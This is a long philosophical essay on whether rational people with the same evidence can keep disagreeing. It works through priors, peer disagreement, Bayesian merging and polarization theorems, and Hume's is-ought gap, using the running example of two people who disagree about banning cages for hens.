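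The surveys are good evidence that people overrate themselves, but not that this is why they disagree about hens. Our DNA also has room to encode other general attitudes, which could cause just as many disputes. If Nora tends to trust published trials and Paul tends to trust people who handle animals, they will disagree about much of farming even if neither considers themselves the better reasoner. Cowen and Hanson accept that some honest disagreements may come from inherited attitudes of this kind, but they do not estimate how many.

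To show that people condemn self-favouring beliefs, Cowen and Hanson mention a judge who hears a case in which he has an interest and a school administrator who picks his own son for an award. Both have something to gain. But we do not usually complain when someone with nothing to gain trusts her own memory over a friend's. People clearly condemn self-interested bias, but it is less clear that they condemn all extra trust in one's own judgment.

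Cowen and Hanson have a more principled objection to self-favouring priors. Nora thinks she reasons better than Paul, but she would admit that if she had been Paul, she would have thought Paul reasons better. How well each of them reasons depends on things like experience and education, but her prior also gives weight to which of them she is, and that adds no information about who reasons better.

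Cowen and Hanson's conclusion is more convincing as a charge of inconsistency than of dishonesty. By their own account, most people deceive themselves about how much they favour their own judgment, and someone who has not noticed a bias can still be an honest truth-seeker. They reply that many people do not really want only the truth, since academics who accept the theory carry on disagreeing. They also estimate how rare exceptions must be. If one person in ten thousand were an exception, and two billion people each had a hundred long conversations, about a thousand pairs should have stopped disagreeing on subjects where self-favouring opinions matter. They know of none, apart from some cults and fans. But such pairs would be easy to miss, because two people who agree have little reason to advertise it.

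### Disputes about where priors came from

If you learned that an experimenter had caused your belief that fleas sing by altering your brain, you would have good reason to drop the belief. In *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, Hanson (2006) asks whether we can treat our ordinary priors differently, when they came from our genes and upbringing rather than from evidence.

He imagines that Nora has opinions about how nature hands out priors, and calls these opinions her pre-prior. His condition, pre-rationality, is that her prior must be what she would get by updating her pre-prior on the news of who received which prior. With q for her pre-prior, p for her prior and H for the claim that barns are healthier:

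q(H given everyone's priors) = p(H)

Nora got a prior of 0.6 and Paul got one of 0.2, but it could have been the reverse. By Hanson's condition, Nora's pre-prior must give H a probability of 0.6 given the actual assignment and 0.2 given the reverse. Suppose she thinks the two assignments were equally likely overall, and ignores all others. By Bayes' rule, she must then think she had a 3/4 chance of getting the higher prior if barns are healthier, but only a 1/3 chance if they are not. She would have to believe that the health of hens is somehow connected with which of two babies got the higher prior. If she thinks her chance was the same whether or not barns are healthier, the two probabilities for H must be equal, so she and Paul must have the same prior.

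Hanson also shows that once Nora takes her own prior into account, she must regard Paul's as giving her no further information about hens. Paul must think the same about hers. So each must believe that they were given a prior that tracks the truth, and that the other person's tracks it only as far as it varies with their own. Genetics does not support this belief. If there were a gene for optimism, Nora and her sister would be equally likely to inherit it, and neither would be more likely to do so when optimism was justified. Upbringing does not support it either, because a child who learns more than another from the adults around her gains better information, not a better prior.

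The argument is powerful because it requires only that each person's own beliefs be consistent, not that Nora and Paul have the same pre-prior. Its weak point is the condition itself. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* describes it as requiring a person to treat the details of her own creation like an update, and judges that it is "not clearly right". To assess her prior, Nora has to use some other set of beliefs, and those came from genes and upbringing too. If a chance origin discredits a prior, it may also discredit the pre-prior, leaving her with no beliefs she can use to assess her prior.

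Hanson can answer that Nora should still correct an inconsistency when she finds one. If she accepts ordinary genetics and knows that she is more hopeful than her sister only because they happened to inherit different genes, she has a reason to discount her hopefulness. His argument works well against particular leanings like this, which she can examine while relying on the rest of her beliefs, but less well against everything she relies on at once.

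### One rational credence or several

*Epistemic Peerhood and the Epistemology of Disagreement* (Simpson, 2013) describes the uniqueness thesis as the claim that a given body of evidence warrants only one rational belief or credence. If this is true even when someone has no evidence, there is only one rational prior, and Harsanyi and Aumann were right.

Roger White defended the thesis in *Epistemic Permissiveness* (2005). Suppose the evidence in a trial made it rational to believe that the defendant is guilty, and equally rational to believe that he is innocent. Instead of weighing the evidence, a juror could then take a pill that gave her one of these beliefs at random. White asks why, if weighing the evidence could rationally lead her to either belief, she should think it a better route to the truth than the pill. Richard Feldman, who also defends the thesis, gives the example of a detective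 who has equally strong evidence against two suspects and knows that only one of them did it. Feldman thinks the detective should suspend judgment rather than pick one.

Miriam Schoenfield replies that people can have different standards for weighing evidence. By Nora's standards, careful weighing is likely to lead to the truth and a random pill is not, so she has no reason to treat the two alike. Thomas Kelly, who also rejects uniqueness, draws on William James's point that we want both to believe truths and to avoid errors. Someone who cares more about believing truths will make up her mind sooner than someone who cares more about avoiding errors, and both can be rational.

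Kelly's point explains why Nora might believe something while Paul suspends judgment. It does less to explain why their credences are 0.6 and 0.2, because stating a credence does not require anyone to decide when the evidence is good enough for belief. Schoenfield's reply covers credences, but only as long as Nora doesn't ask where her standards came from. If growing up in Paul's family would have given her his standards, she faces Hanson's problem again. Even if standards differ, Dorst points out in *Rational Polarization* that under standard Bayesian assumptions, which he rejects, it is irrational to polarize in a way you can predict, whatever your standards.

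Even if only one credence is rational, people may be unable to tell which. Jurors hear the same evidence and still disagree, and the philosopher Gideon Rosen, whom Simpson quotes, concludes that "the mere fact of disagreement does not mean that someone is being unreasonable". So Nora still needs to know what to do when someone she respects reaches a different answer from the same evidence.

### Giving an equal's opinion equal weight

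An epistemic peer is someone you think is as likely as you to be right about a question if the two of you disagree. Elga (2006) uses this definition in *Reflection and Disagreement*, while other philosophers define peers as people with the same evidence and equal intellectual virtues. Someone can meet one definition but not the other. Cosker-Rowland (2017) observes in *The epistemology of moral disagreement* that a professional mathematician has better mathematical skills than most of us but is no more likely to be right about 4 × 12.

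According to Elga's equal weight view, if you and a peer reach opposite conclusions, you should think your peer is as likely to be right as you are. He argues for this with a series of horse races. You and a friend watch from the stands, and you begin by thinking that you are equally good at judging who won. Suppose that when you disagreed about a race, you could reasonably be 70 per cent confident that you were right, simply because the judgment was yours. After ten disagreements, treating the races as independent, you would be about 85 per cent confident that you had been right in most of them. After a hundred you would be practically certain, and would conclude that you were the better judge, even though nobody had told you who won any of the races. Elga calls this bootstrapping, and thinks it absurd that you could discover your superiority just by noting that your friend keeps disagreeing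 with you.

The view does not require you to take every answer seriously. In an example Elga borrows from David Christensen, you and a friend divide a modest restaurant bill. You calculate that each share is $28, and she calculates $280. You can be confident that she is wrong, because before doing the sum you would have expected to be right in any case where her answer struck you as insane. Elga therefore refines the rule. Your credence that you are right should equal the credence you would have had before thinking the question through, given what you later learn about the circumstances of the disagreement. Those circumstances include how confident each of you is, how much coffee you have drunk and how absurd each of you finds the other's answer, but not the detailed reasoning that led you to your answer.

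Kelly's rival proposal, the right-reasons view, is that the correct response depends on who judged the evidence correctly. Suppose the reports on hens do support Nora's conclusion and Paul has misread them. Kelly's view implies that she should keep her opinion and he should change his, even though both feel equally sure. Elga objects that bootstrapping is just as absurd for someone who is in fact the better judge. Even if you did call most of the races correctly, comparing your answers with your friend's gives you no evidence that you did.

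Simpson adds that the right-reasons view is of little use to people who cannot tell which of them has made the mistake. Kelly came to accept part of this, writing in 2010 that even someone who has judged the evidence correctly should give a peer's opinion some weight, because she has no infallible way to tell who got it right. But he also argued that the equal weight view lets facts about what people believe override the evidence they began with. If two peers are equally confident in opposite answers, each ends up with a confidence of 1/2, whether the evidence was strong or weak.

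White similarly objects that the equal weight view seems to imply that your credence in your own answer should match your expected reliability. If you are usually right 70 per cent of the time, you could never be more than 70 per cent confident, even with excellent evidence. In *Veiled Disagreement*, Pasnau (2014) answers that we should measure reliability more finely. A pupil who gets 90 per cent of arithmetic questions right may get 98 per cent of word problems right but only 60 per cent of graphing problems. When she sees that a question is a word problem, that evidence can make her more confident. If she and a classmate are equally good at word problems too, she should give the classmate's answer the same weight as her own.

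Elga's argument is hard to resist when people can compare only their verdicts, as at the races. When they can return to the evidence, they should re-examine it as well as count opinions. Nora and Paul can reread the reports, and if one of them finds a mistake that the other recognises, they no longer have to split the difference.

### Ann and Beth

The equal weight view seems to require too much. Thoughtful people disagree about almost every important moral and political question, so anyone who followed the view might have to suspend judgment on nearly all of them. Elga calls this the problem of spinelessness and answers it with an example about abortion. The philosopher Robert Fogelin also used abortion to illustrate disagreements that argument cannot resolve.

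Ann and Beth are friends at opposite ends of the political spectrum who disagree about whether abortion is morally permissible. They have also discussed whether human beings have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from certain terminally ill infants, and whether rights have a prominent place in the correct ethical theory. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these questions. So even when she sets aside her own reasoning about abortion, she expects Beth to be the one who is wrong about it. She may think Beth clever, honest and well informed, but she does not count her as a peer on this question, and the equal weight view does not require her to move halfway towards Beth's opinion. If she thinks Beth has been wrong often enough on related matters, the view requires her to become more confident when she hears that Beth disagrees. By the same reasoning, Beth need not count Ann as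 a peer.

You can judge your friend's ability at arithmetic from her training and past results, without relying on your own answer to the problem. Moral and political questions are different, because people who disagree about one tend to disagree about related ones.

Elga considers the objection that Ann has no right to assume she is correct about the linked questions, because Beth disputes those too. According to the objection, Ann should treat them all as one large question, set aside everything she believes about it, and then ask whether Beth is as likely as she is to be right. Ann could no longer count Beth's views on souls or rights against her, and would apparently have to suspend judgment after all.

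Elga replies that once Ann has set so much aside, there is no fact about what she would think of Beth. In his example, you can say what you think of the singer Jennifer Lopez if you set aside what you have read in the tabloids, but not if you set aside your beliefs that humans have bodies and that the Earth exists, because nearly everything else you believe about her depends on those. Ann's views about souls, rights and infants are similarly central to her moral outlook. She might try to judge Beth by Beth's ability in mathematics, etiquette or film criticism, but she would then need an opinion about which of these abilities make someone good at ethics, and that opinion is part of the outlook she is supposed to have set aside. Ann therefore has no neutral standpoint from which to compare herself with Beth, so the equal weight view gives no definite instruction about the cluster as a whole.

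Simpson has two objections to this reply. First, some intellectual virtues matter in every subject. He takes some friends' religious views more seriously than others' because he knows those friends are intelligent, thoughtful and well informed, even though he disagrees deeply with them about religion. Ann could judge Beth in the same way. Second, even if Ann has no neutral way to compare herself with Beth, that doesn't entitle her to consider herself the better judge. We normally withhold judgment when we have no decisive reason to accept either of two claims, and Ann should do so about whether she or Beth is more reliable. Simpson also thinks Elga's result is backwards, because Ann would have to take small disagreements with her allies seriously but could dismiss large ones with her opponents.

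Simpson is right that the lack of a neutral standpoint gives Ann no positive reason to trust herself over Beth. But if people always needed a reason that did not depend on anything in dispute, they would have to give up much more than their moral opinions. Cosker-Rowland reports an example from Jason Decker and Daniel Groll, who discuss young-earth creationists who think that their pastors are the real experts on the age of the Earth and that God planted the fossils as misleading evidence. A biologist has no argument against them that avoids every point they dispute, but she still knows that the Earth is millions of years old. Ann could claim to be in the same position as the biologist, but so could Beth.

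Pasnau thinks there is a neutral standpoint. He proposes that Ann look at the dispute from behind a veil of ignorance, an idea borrowed from political philosophy. She would know all the arguments, how each person reached her conclusion and how confident each is, but not which of the two she is or where she stands on anything they dispute. This lets her examine their reasoning, which Elga's rule forbids. Pasnau's example is a pupil called Tommy who picks answer C for every word problem. Anyone who compares his method with a classmate's should see that his is worse, and Tommy himself would probably admit it. Ann and Beth would find it harder to agree on whose method is worse, since each would defend her own. If nothing else separated them, Ann would have to suspend judgment from behind the veil. Pasnau accepts this result, but adds that people still have to act and build institutions together,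 and suspending judgment gives them no guidance on how. His proposal also faces Elga's problem, because behind the veil Ann has to weigh the arguments using whatever beliefs she has left.

Few people disagree about as much as Ann and Beth do. Elga himself says that if they disagreed only about abortion and a few closely related questions, they might well be peers, and each would have to give the other's view significant weight. Cosker-Rowland argues that this narrower kind of disagreement is more common. People on both sides of the abortion debate agree that it is wrong to enslave people, or to torture and kill innocent people for fun. People who disagree about the moral status of animals often agree about nearly every other moral question. Nora and Paul may disagree only this narrowly, and if Nora respects Paul's moral thinking in general, she has some reason to count him as a peer about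 hens.

Katia Vavova thinks this reasoning fails when a disagreement comes from basic moral beliefs that neither person derives from any others. In such a case, she argues, Nora has no positive reason to think that Paul is as likely as she is to be right. Cosker-Rowland answers that Nora's respect for Paul's judgment on other moral questions is such a reason, even if the moral status of hens is a basic belief for both of them. How good a reason it is depends on which questions they agree about. Nearly everyone condemns slavery, so Nora learns little about how well Paul judges harder cases from the fact that he does too. She learns more if he also agrees with her about questions that divide thoughtful people, such as euthanasia or the death penalty. The more of these they agree on, the harder it is for her to dismiss his view about hens.

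## Whether enough shared evidence removes different priors

Nora and Paul need not settle which of them is the better judge if more evidence would bring them to agree anyway. Opinions merge when people with different priors come to have the same credences as they see the same evidence. In 1962 the statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem about people who have different priors but the same information, whereas Aumann's theorem is about people who share a prior but have different information. Bayesians have often used theorems like Blackwell and Dubins's to answer the complaint that priors are merely subjective. According to Stewart and Nielsen's *Another Approach to Consensus and Maximally Informed Opinions with Increasing Evidence*, they answer that the subjectivity is temporary, because sufficiently similar priors lead to agreement in the long run.

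### What Blackwell and Dubins proved

Suppose Nora and Paul watch someone toss a coin repeatedly. Each has a credence for every event in the endless series of tosses, from "the next toss is heads" to "exactly half of all tosses are heads in the long run". Both update by Bayes' rule after each toss. The gap between them is the largest difference between their credences in any event still to come. It is 0 if they agree about every such event, and 1 if one is certain that an event will happen and the other is certain that it won't.

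The theorem's main condition is called absolute continuity. If Paul gives positive probability to everything Nora thinks possible, then Nora must give probability 1 to the gap shrinking towards zero. If Nora also gives positive probability to everything Paul thinks possible, he must expect the same.

QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* sets out the proof. It tracks a ratio: the probability Nora gave to the tosses so far, divided by the probability Paul gave them. While their forecasts differ, new tosses move this ratio in favour of whoever forecast better. The condition guarantees that the ratio eventually settles at a positive number. Further tosses then hardly move it, so their forecasts of everything to come must be nearly the same.

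Opinions can merge slowly. QuantEcon simulated a sceptic who initially expected 11 per cent heads and an optimist who expected 89 per cent. After 600 tosses of a coin that lands heads 65 per cent of the time, their credences for the next toss differed by only about one percentage point, but the largest gap between their credences for any future event was still 23 points. In another simulation, with 80 coins drawn at random from the sceptic's prior, this largest gap averaged 30 points after 2,000 tosses. It closed most slowly for coins that almost never landed heads, because the optimist had thought such coins extremely unlikely.

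If the condition fails, opinions may never begin to merge. Suppose Nora is certain that the coin lands heads 75 per cent of the time, and Paul is certain that it lands heads 30 per cent of the time. Both will attribute any surprising run of tosses to chance, so their forecasts will stay 45 percentage points apart forever.

### How demanding the condition is

If there were only a few possibilities, the condition would exclude only dogmatists. But there are too many endless series of tosses for anyone to give each a positive probability. Everyone therefore gives some events zero probability, and the condition requires Nora and Paul to give it to the same events. Nielsen and Stewart (2021), in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, argue that rationality does not require this. They also point out that the condition is a poor guide to how much people disagree, since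 it allows credences of 0.99 and 0.01 in the same event but not 0.000001 and 0.

They then prove the Bayesian Consensus-or-Polarization Law, which covers people who meet the condition only partly. Polarization means that credences move further apart after the same evidence, and here the gap grows towards 1. Suppose Paul spreads his prior evenly over every possible bias of the coin, so that he gives zero probability to any exact figure. Nora gives a probability of 0.7 to the same even spread, and 0.3 to the coin being exactly fair. Nora thinks everything possible that Paul does, so Paul is certain that their credences will merge. But she also thinks the coin could be exactly fair, to which Paul gives zero probability. By the law, she must therefore give probability 0.7 to merging, 0.3 to polarization, and none to anything in between, such as a gap that settles at 0.6. If the coin is fair,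 she will grow ever more certain that exactly half of all tosses are heads in the long run, while Paul will always give that zero probability.

In this example Nora and Paul would still agree about the next toss, since both would come to expect heads about half the time. So people can be extremely polarized, in the law's sense, about an event that nobody could ever observe. Such polarization matters more when people are certain of different coins, because then they also disagree about every toss.

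Miller and Sanchirico (1997), in *Almost Everybody Disagrees Almost All the Time*, examine how often two people's priors would meet the condition if they were drawn at random. They prove that, under a very broad definition of drawing priors at random, the probability is zero that two people shown the same endless series of zeros and ones have any chance of coming to agree even about the next digit. This is a good reason to doubt that Bayes' rule alone produces agreement. It applies less to Nora and Paul, who did not draw their priors from the set of all mathematically possible ones. People have similar brains and grow up in the same world, and most of them expect a coin to go on behaving as it has so far. Miller and Sanchirico want theories of learning to include restrictions on belief based on evidence about how people actually think.

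### Agreeing about the reports but not about the claim

Parmigiani's 2012 lecture, *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, summarizes the theorem as "All rational (and not too opinionated) agents will agree given enough common data". This omits that the theorem covers only questions that the data would eventually settle. If the data are a series of reports, those are questions about future reports, which may not include the question that people care about.

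Suppose Nora and Paul want to know whether a flock has a parasite, and both have a credence of 0.5 that it does. They have a test kit that gives the right answer 90 per cent of the time, unless the factory swapped the "positive" and "negative" labels, in which case it is right only 10 per cent of the time. Nora trusts the factory and has a credence of 0.8 that the labels are correct. Paul has had trouble with the factory before, and his credence is 0.2. Both think that the labels have nothing to do with whether the flock is infected, so there are four possibilities:

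| Flock | Labels | Chance of a positive result | Nora's prior | Paul's prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| infected | correct | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| infected | swapped | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| healthy | correct | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| healthy | swapped | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The first result is positive. For Nora, the probability that the flock is infected and tests positive is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.37, and the probability that it is healthy and tests positive is 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.13. Her credence that the flock is infected rises to 0.37 ÷ 0.50 = 0.74. The same calculation with Paul's priors lowers his credence to 0.26. They agreed before the test, but after seeing the same result, Nora thinks the flock is probably infected and Paul thinks it probably isn't.

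More tests would not resolve their disagreement. If they tested the flock thousands of times and 90 per cent of the results were positive, only the first and last rows of the table would remain, because in the other two nearly all the results would have been negative. Nora gave the remaining rows 0.4 and 0.1, so her credence in an infection would settle at 0.8. Paul gave them 0.1 and 0.4, so his would settle at 0.2. Both would then give the next result a 0.9 probability of being positive.

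This does not contradict the theorem, because Nora and Paul never disagreed about what the results would be. Each thought it equally likely that 90 per cent or 10 per cent would be positive, so they agreed on the probability of every possible series of results. They disagreed about how the results were connected with the parasite, and the tests could not settle that, because an infected flock with correct labels produces exactly the same results as a healthy flock with swapped ones.

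Testing the kit on a second flock that they know is infected would help, because a positive result is nine times as likely if the labels are correct as if they are swapped. One positive result raises Paul's credence that the first flock is infected from 0.2 to 0.69. A second raises his to 0.95 and Nora's to above 0.99. So people who disagree about a source should test it on questions whose answers they already know. If there are no such questions, they may never resolve their disagreement.

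The example does not depend on the odd idea of a kit that is usually wrong. As *Polarization and disagreement* reports, Leah Henderson and Alexander Gebharter showed in 2021 that people can polarize even if they differ only in how reliable they think their sources are. Trust can also depend on what people already believe. If Nora had begun with a credence of 0.7 that the flock was infected, the first positive result would also have raised her trust in the labels, from 0.8 to about 0.89. In *Bayesian agents polarize*, Olsson argues that judging a source partly by whether it tells people what they expected helps explain why simulated groups of Bayesians polarize.

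### When a small doubt is enough

Nora and Paul had very different opinions about the labels. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, prove that two such people need not end up close together, even if each is almost certain how to read the results.

Suppose Nora's credence that a flock is infected is 1/3 and Paul's is 2/3. Both are almost certain that a new test kit works. Nora expects it to be right 75 per cent of the time and Paul expects 77 per cent, each give or take half a point. Each also sees a tiny probability that the kit is useless, in which case all percentages of positive results are equally likely, whether or not the flock is infected.

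After a huge number of tests, 75 per cent are positive. Nora expected exactly this percentage from an infected flock, so she becomes practically certain that the flock is infected. Paul expected 77 per cent from an infected flock and 23 per cent from a healthy one. With so many tests, luck cannot explain the two-point difference, so he concludes that the kit is useless and returns to his initial 2/3 probability of infection. They end up 1/3 apart. Any other percentage would have left them at least as far apart, however small their initial doubts about the kit. Before the tests, each was almost certain of learning the truth and almost certain that the other would not learn it.

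People do sometimes reason as Paul does, though he may seem too quick to give up on the kit. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of inspectors looking for a secret nuclear weapons programme. Radioactive residue at three sites would be strong evidence of one, but residue everywhere in the country would make the inspectors start to suspect their instruments.

Acemoglu and colleagues show that adding a vanishingly small doubt of this sort to any model in which people are certain how to read the signals can produce a large and lasting disagreement. But not every small doubt has this effect. Suppose Paul thinks the kit's true accuracy could be any distance from his best guess, with larger errors less likely than smaller ones. A result of 75 per cent is much closer to 77 than to 23. If his probability for an error falls very quickly as the error gets larger, as on a bell curve, he will take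 75 per cent as overwhelming evidence of infection and agree with Nora. If it falls more slowly, for example as the inverse square of the error, he will keep some doubt however small he thinks the errors are likely to be.

How much they disagree then depends on how far apart their expectations of the signals' accuracy were. By Acemoglu and colleagues' formula, if two people both start at a probability of 1/2, and one expects 60 per cent accuracy and the other 90, they would end up about 0.26 apart. If they expected 75 and 77 per cent, the difference would be less than 0.002. People with exactly the same beliefs about how the signals work end up agreeing.

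Another of their theorems limits the practical importance of the result. If two people would have agreed without the small doubt, their credences can still come close together with it and stay close for a long time before they separate. The smaller the doubt, the longer this period can be. Nora and Paul will see only a limited number of trials, so they may never see enough for such a doubt to separate them. Their disagreement is more likely to come from large differences in trust, because those can divide people after a single report.

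### Moving apart on the same evidence

The trial of hens in barns moved Nora and Paul in the same direction because they agreed on how strongly an improvement supported the claim. Nielsen and Stewart show that evidence pushes each of two people away from the other's opinion of a claim only if one thinks the evidence is more likely when the claim is true and the other thinks it is more likely when the claim is false.

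This can happen even when nobody doubts the evidence. In one of their examples, two polling experts forecast an election with four candidates, two from each party. The first expert gives the Red candidates chances of 1/6 and 1/4, for a party total of 5/12. The second gives them 1/2 and 1/12, for a total of 7/12. The primaries then leave one candidate from each party. The first expert had given the Red nominee 1/6 and her opponent 1/3, and now puts Red's chance of winning at 1/3. The second had given them 1/2 and 1/4, and now puts Red's chance at 2/3. The same news lowers the first expert's estimate and raises the second's because the first thinks Red chose its weaker candidate and the second thinks it chose its stronger one.

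People can even polarize on several questions at once. In *Bayesian Polarization*, Danenberg (2026) considers a liberal and a conservative who want to know which policies are best on the economy and on immigration. The liberal thinks there are eight equally likely cases. Liberal policies are best on both issues in three of them, conservative policies are best on both in one, and each side is right about one issue in the other four. So her credence that the liberal policy is best is 5/8 on each issue. The conservative's opinions mirror hers, so his credence is 3/8.

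Both then learn that the same side is right about both issues, but not which side, which removes the four mixed cases. The liberal is left with three cases in favour of liberal policies and one against, so her credence in those policies becomes 3/4 on both issues, while the conservative's becomes 1/4. The evidence favoured neither side, but it gave each of them a reason to extend their confidence about one issue to the other.

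Danenberg proves that, for two questions with two possible answers each, this is essentially the only kind of public evidence that can permanently polarize people on both. Sandeep Baliga, Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff had already shown that people who consider a single question, and agree how likely the evidence is under each answer, cannot polarize on it. Danenberg extends their result to several questions, showing that no evidence can polarize people on every combination of answers as well as on each question separately. The liberal and the conservative, for example, now agree completely that one side is right about both issues, though they disagree about which side it is.

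### Polarization that people can foresee

Dorst accepts that rational people can polarize in these models, but thinks the models miss the most puzzling thing about polarization, which is that people can often predict which way their own opinions will move. In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen was choosing between Harvard and Oxford for graduate school. He had no opinion on whether there is a real distinction between statements true by meaning alone and statements true because of how the world is. Most students at Oxford believed in the distinction and most at Harvard did not, so he could predict how his opinion would change once he had chosen. But choosing Oxford gave him no evidence about the distinction.

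Standard Bayesian models do not allow this, because a person's present credence must equal the average of the credences she might have later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Dorst calls this Reflection, and mathematicians call it the martingale property. Before the first test of the flock, Nora thought positive and negative results equally likely, and she expected to move to 0.74 or 0.26, which average 0.5. Someone who had already seen the result could have predicted that she and Paul would move apart, but neither of them could have predicted the direction. Danenberg's liberal is in the same position. If she had expected to learn that one side is right about both issues, she should have believed it already. A common prior makes other people's opinions unpredictable in a similar way, but Reflection concerns a single person and needs no common prior.

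One could reply that people do not know which way their opinions will move. Dorst cites a study in which 30.3 per cent of students became more liberal at college and 16.8 per cent became more conservative. In *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, he therefore gives an argument that does not depend on knowing the direction. In his example, Nathan is an American with no political opinions. His credence is 0.5 that abortion is wrong and 0.5 that guns increase safety, and he sees no connection between the two claims, so his credence that they are both true or both false is 0.5. But he knows that most people who take up politics come to accept both claims or reject both. Suppose he thinks there is at least a 40 per cent chance that he will become at least 70 per cent confident that both are true, and the same chance that he will become at least 70 per cent confident that both are false. His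 expected future credence that the claims are both true or both false is then at least 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, which is higher than his present 0.5.

Perhaps Nathan should have seen a connection from the start, since if Republicans are right about abortion they may be more likely to be right about guns. Dorst answers with a more general argument, which uses covariance, a measure of how strongly two things go together. If Reflection holds, then:

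covariance of the two claims now = expected covariance of the claims later + covariance of his later credences in them

Nathan has no reason to expect that he will later see the claims as less closely connected than he does now, so the first term on the right is at least as large as the left side. He also expects his later credences to rise or fall together, so the second term is positive. The two sides therefore cannot be equal, whatever connection he saw at first. A reader of the essay objected that colleges may not make people liberal, because liberals may be more likely to go to college. That could explain some of the figures for students, but it does not explain Nathan's case, because he starts with no leanings.

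So either foreseeable polarization is irrational or the standard model is wrong. Dorst thinks the model is wrong, because it assumes that a rational person is always sure what her evidence supports. His example is a word puzzle. After a fair coin is tossed, Haley gets a few seconds to look at a string of letters with blanks, such as P_A_ET. The string can be completed to make a word only if the coin landed heads. There is a 1/2 chance that there is no word, a 1/4 chance that there is one and she finds it ("planet"), and a 1/4 chance that there is one and she misses it.

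On the standard model, Haley becomes certain of heads if she finds a word and drops to 1/3 if she does not, so her average credence is still 1/2. Dorst suggests that a string with a hidden word may also look subtly like a word. Her evidence then supports a credence of 2/3 if she misses a word that is there, and 1/3 if there is no word. Her evidence is ambiguous because she cannot tell which of these two cases she is in. Her expected rational credence in heads is 1/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 1/3, or about 0.58, up from 0.5. Each puzzle can be expected to make her more accurate, but over many puzzles her average confidence in heads will predictably rise. Dorst thinks political arguments can work the same way. If Nora finds it easier to spot flaws in arguments against her opinion than in arguments for it, she may become more confident by examining both, even though each examination was a sensible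 way to look for the truth. Dorst also proves that if rational updates are those that people can expect to improve their decisions, predictable polarization can be rational only when the evidence is ambiguous in this way.

*Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization*, a post on the forum LessWrong, defends the standard model. It argues that if Haley notices that the string looks like a word, she can update on this by Bayes' rule, and if she doesn't notice, it can't guide her. Once she has a credence for every combination of what she might notice and whether there is a word, the ambiguity and the predictable rise both disappear. On this view, being able to foresee where your opinions will drift is a sign that your reasoning is going wrong somewhere.

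A commenter on the post adds an argument about bets. If Haley expects to become more confident of heads, she should expect a ticket that pays out on tails to be worth less to her later. Someone could then guarantee a profit by buying a heads ticket from her at today's price and arranging today to buy the tails ticket at the lower price she expects. Dorst can answer that Haley still thinks tails has an even chance, so she would refuse to sell at that lower price in advance. He also proves that nobody can guarantee a profit from someone who updates as he describes. But the commenter asks why she should refuse if she expects the ticket to be worth less to her as soon as the puzzle is over.

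The defence of the standard model is convincing for someone who can list everything she might notice and say in advance what it would mean. Nobody can do this for years of political conversation, as the post admits. Dorst's account is more useful for judging people with ordinary abilities, but it depends on his claim that Haley's evidence can support a credence of 2/3 even when she cannot know that it does. Someone who thinks rational people can respond only to what they can recognise will reject that claim and say that Haley made the best of a limited ability to find words. Both sides can agree that if Nora can predict that two years at an animal charity would make her surer that barns are healthier, whatever the trials show, she should ask now how much of that new confidence would come from evidence about hens.

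## Which premises an argument needs both sides to share

Suppose the trials do lead Nora and Paul to the same credences about how hens fare in cages and in barns, what barns cost and what a ban would do to the price of eggs. Nora still concludes that the law ought to ban cages, and Paul concludes that it ought not to. Whether one of them must have reasoned badly depends on whether facts like these can settle what people ought to do.

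### From "is" to "ought"

In 1739 the Scottish philosopher David Hume complained that writers on morality begin with what is the case, about God or human affairs, and then suddenly start saying what ought to be the case. He asked them to explain how an "ought" could follow from an "is". Philosophers now use the name Hume's law for the principle that purely descriptive premises never entail a normative conclusion, meaning one about what ought to be. Premises entail a conclusion if it cannot be false when they are all true. "Hens in cages cannot spread their wings" does not entail "we ought to ban cages". The conclusion does follow if we add "we ought to ban anything that stops hens from spreading their wings", but that premise already contains an "ought".

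The logician Arthur Prior, himself a New Zealander, showed in 1960 that the law is false if we state it this simply. Pigden (2025), in *Barriers to Entailment*, a review of Gillian Russell's book of the same name, sets out Prior's argument as two inferences. The first runs:

Many people in England drink tea. Therefore, either many people in England drink tea or we ought to shoot every New Zealander.

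This is valid, because an "either–or" claim is true whenever one of its halves is. The second runs:

It is false that many people in England drink tea. Either many people in England drink tea or we ought to shoot every New Zealander. Therefore, we ought to shoot every New Zealander.

This is valid too. If the "either–or" sentence is normative, the first inference reaches a normative conclusion from a descriptive premise. If it is not normative, the second inference does.

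This would change nobody's mind about New Zealanders, but if the law has silly exceptions, it might also have serious ones. So in *How to Prove Hume's Law*, Russell restates the law in a form she can prove. She considers every way the world could go and marks some of these possible worlds as ideal. "Farmers ought to use barns" is true if farmers use barns in all the ideal worlds. People with different moral standards mark different worlds. Russell counts a claim as normative if changing only the marks can turn it from true to false. "Many people in England drink tea" is not normative, because its truth doesn't depend on the marks.

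Her theorem is that descriptive premises entail a normative conclusion only if, whenever the premises are true, the conclusion is true wherever we put the marks. To prove it, suppose there is a case in which the premises are true but some way of placing the marks makes the conclusion false. Moving the marks to those places leaves the premises true, because they are descriptive. So the premises can be true while the conclusion is false, which means they do not entail it.

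Prior's first inference falls under the exception because, once tea-drinking is common in England, the "either–or" sentence is true whatever ought to happen to New Zealanders. His second inference does not start from only descriptive premises, because if tea-drinking is not common, the truth of the "either–or" sentence depends entirely on the marks.

The exception also covers a more useful inference, which George Mavrodes raised against Hume's law in 1964. Many philosophers think that people ought to do only what they can do. If that is right and no builder could convert every shed by January, it is false that farmers ought to convert them all by then. In Russell's system the ideal worlds are always possible ones, so nobody can mark the worlds in a way that demands the impossible. Paul could therefore defeat one version of Nora's proposal with facts alone, provided they both accept that "ought"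 implies "can".

Facts alone entail an "ought" only if that "ought" holds by every moral standard. Because the theorem identifies this shared condition, it is not empty, even though its exception covers exactly the cases in which descriptive premises entail a normative conclusion. "We ought to ban cages" is true by Nora's standards and false by Paul's, and the facts about hens are the same for both. No list of facts they agree on entails the ban, so agreeing on every fact would not by itself make them agree on what ought to be done.

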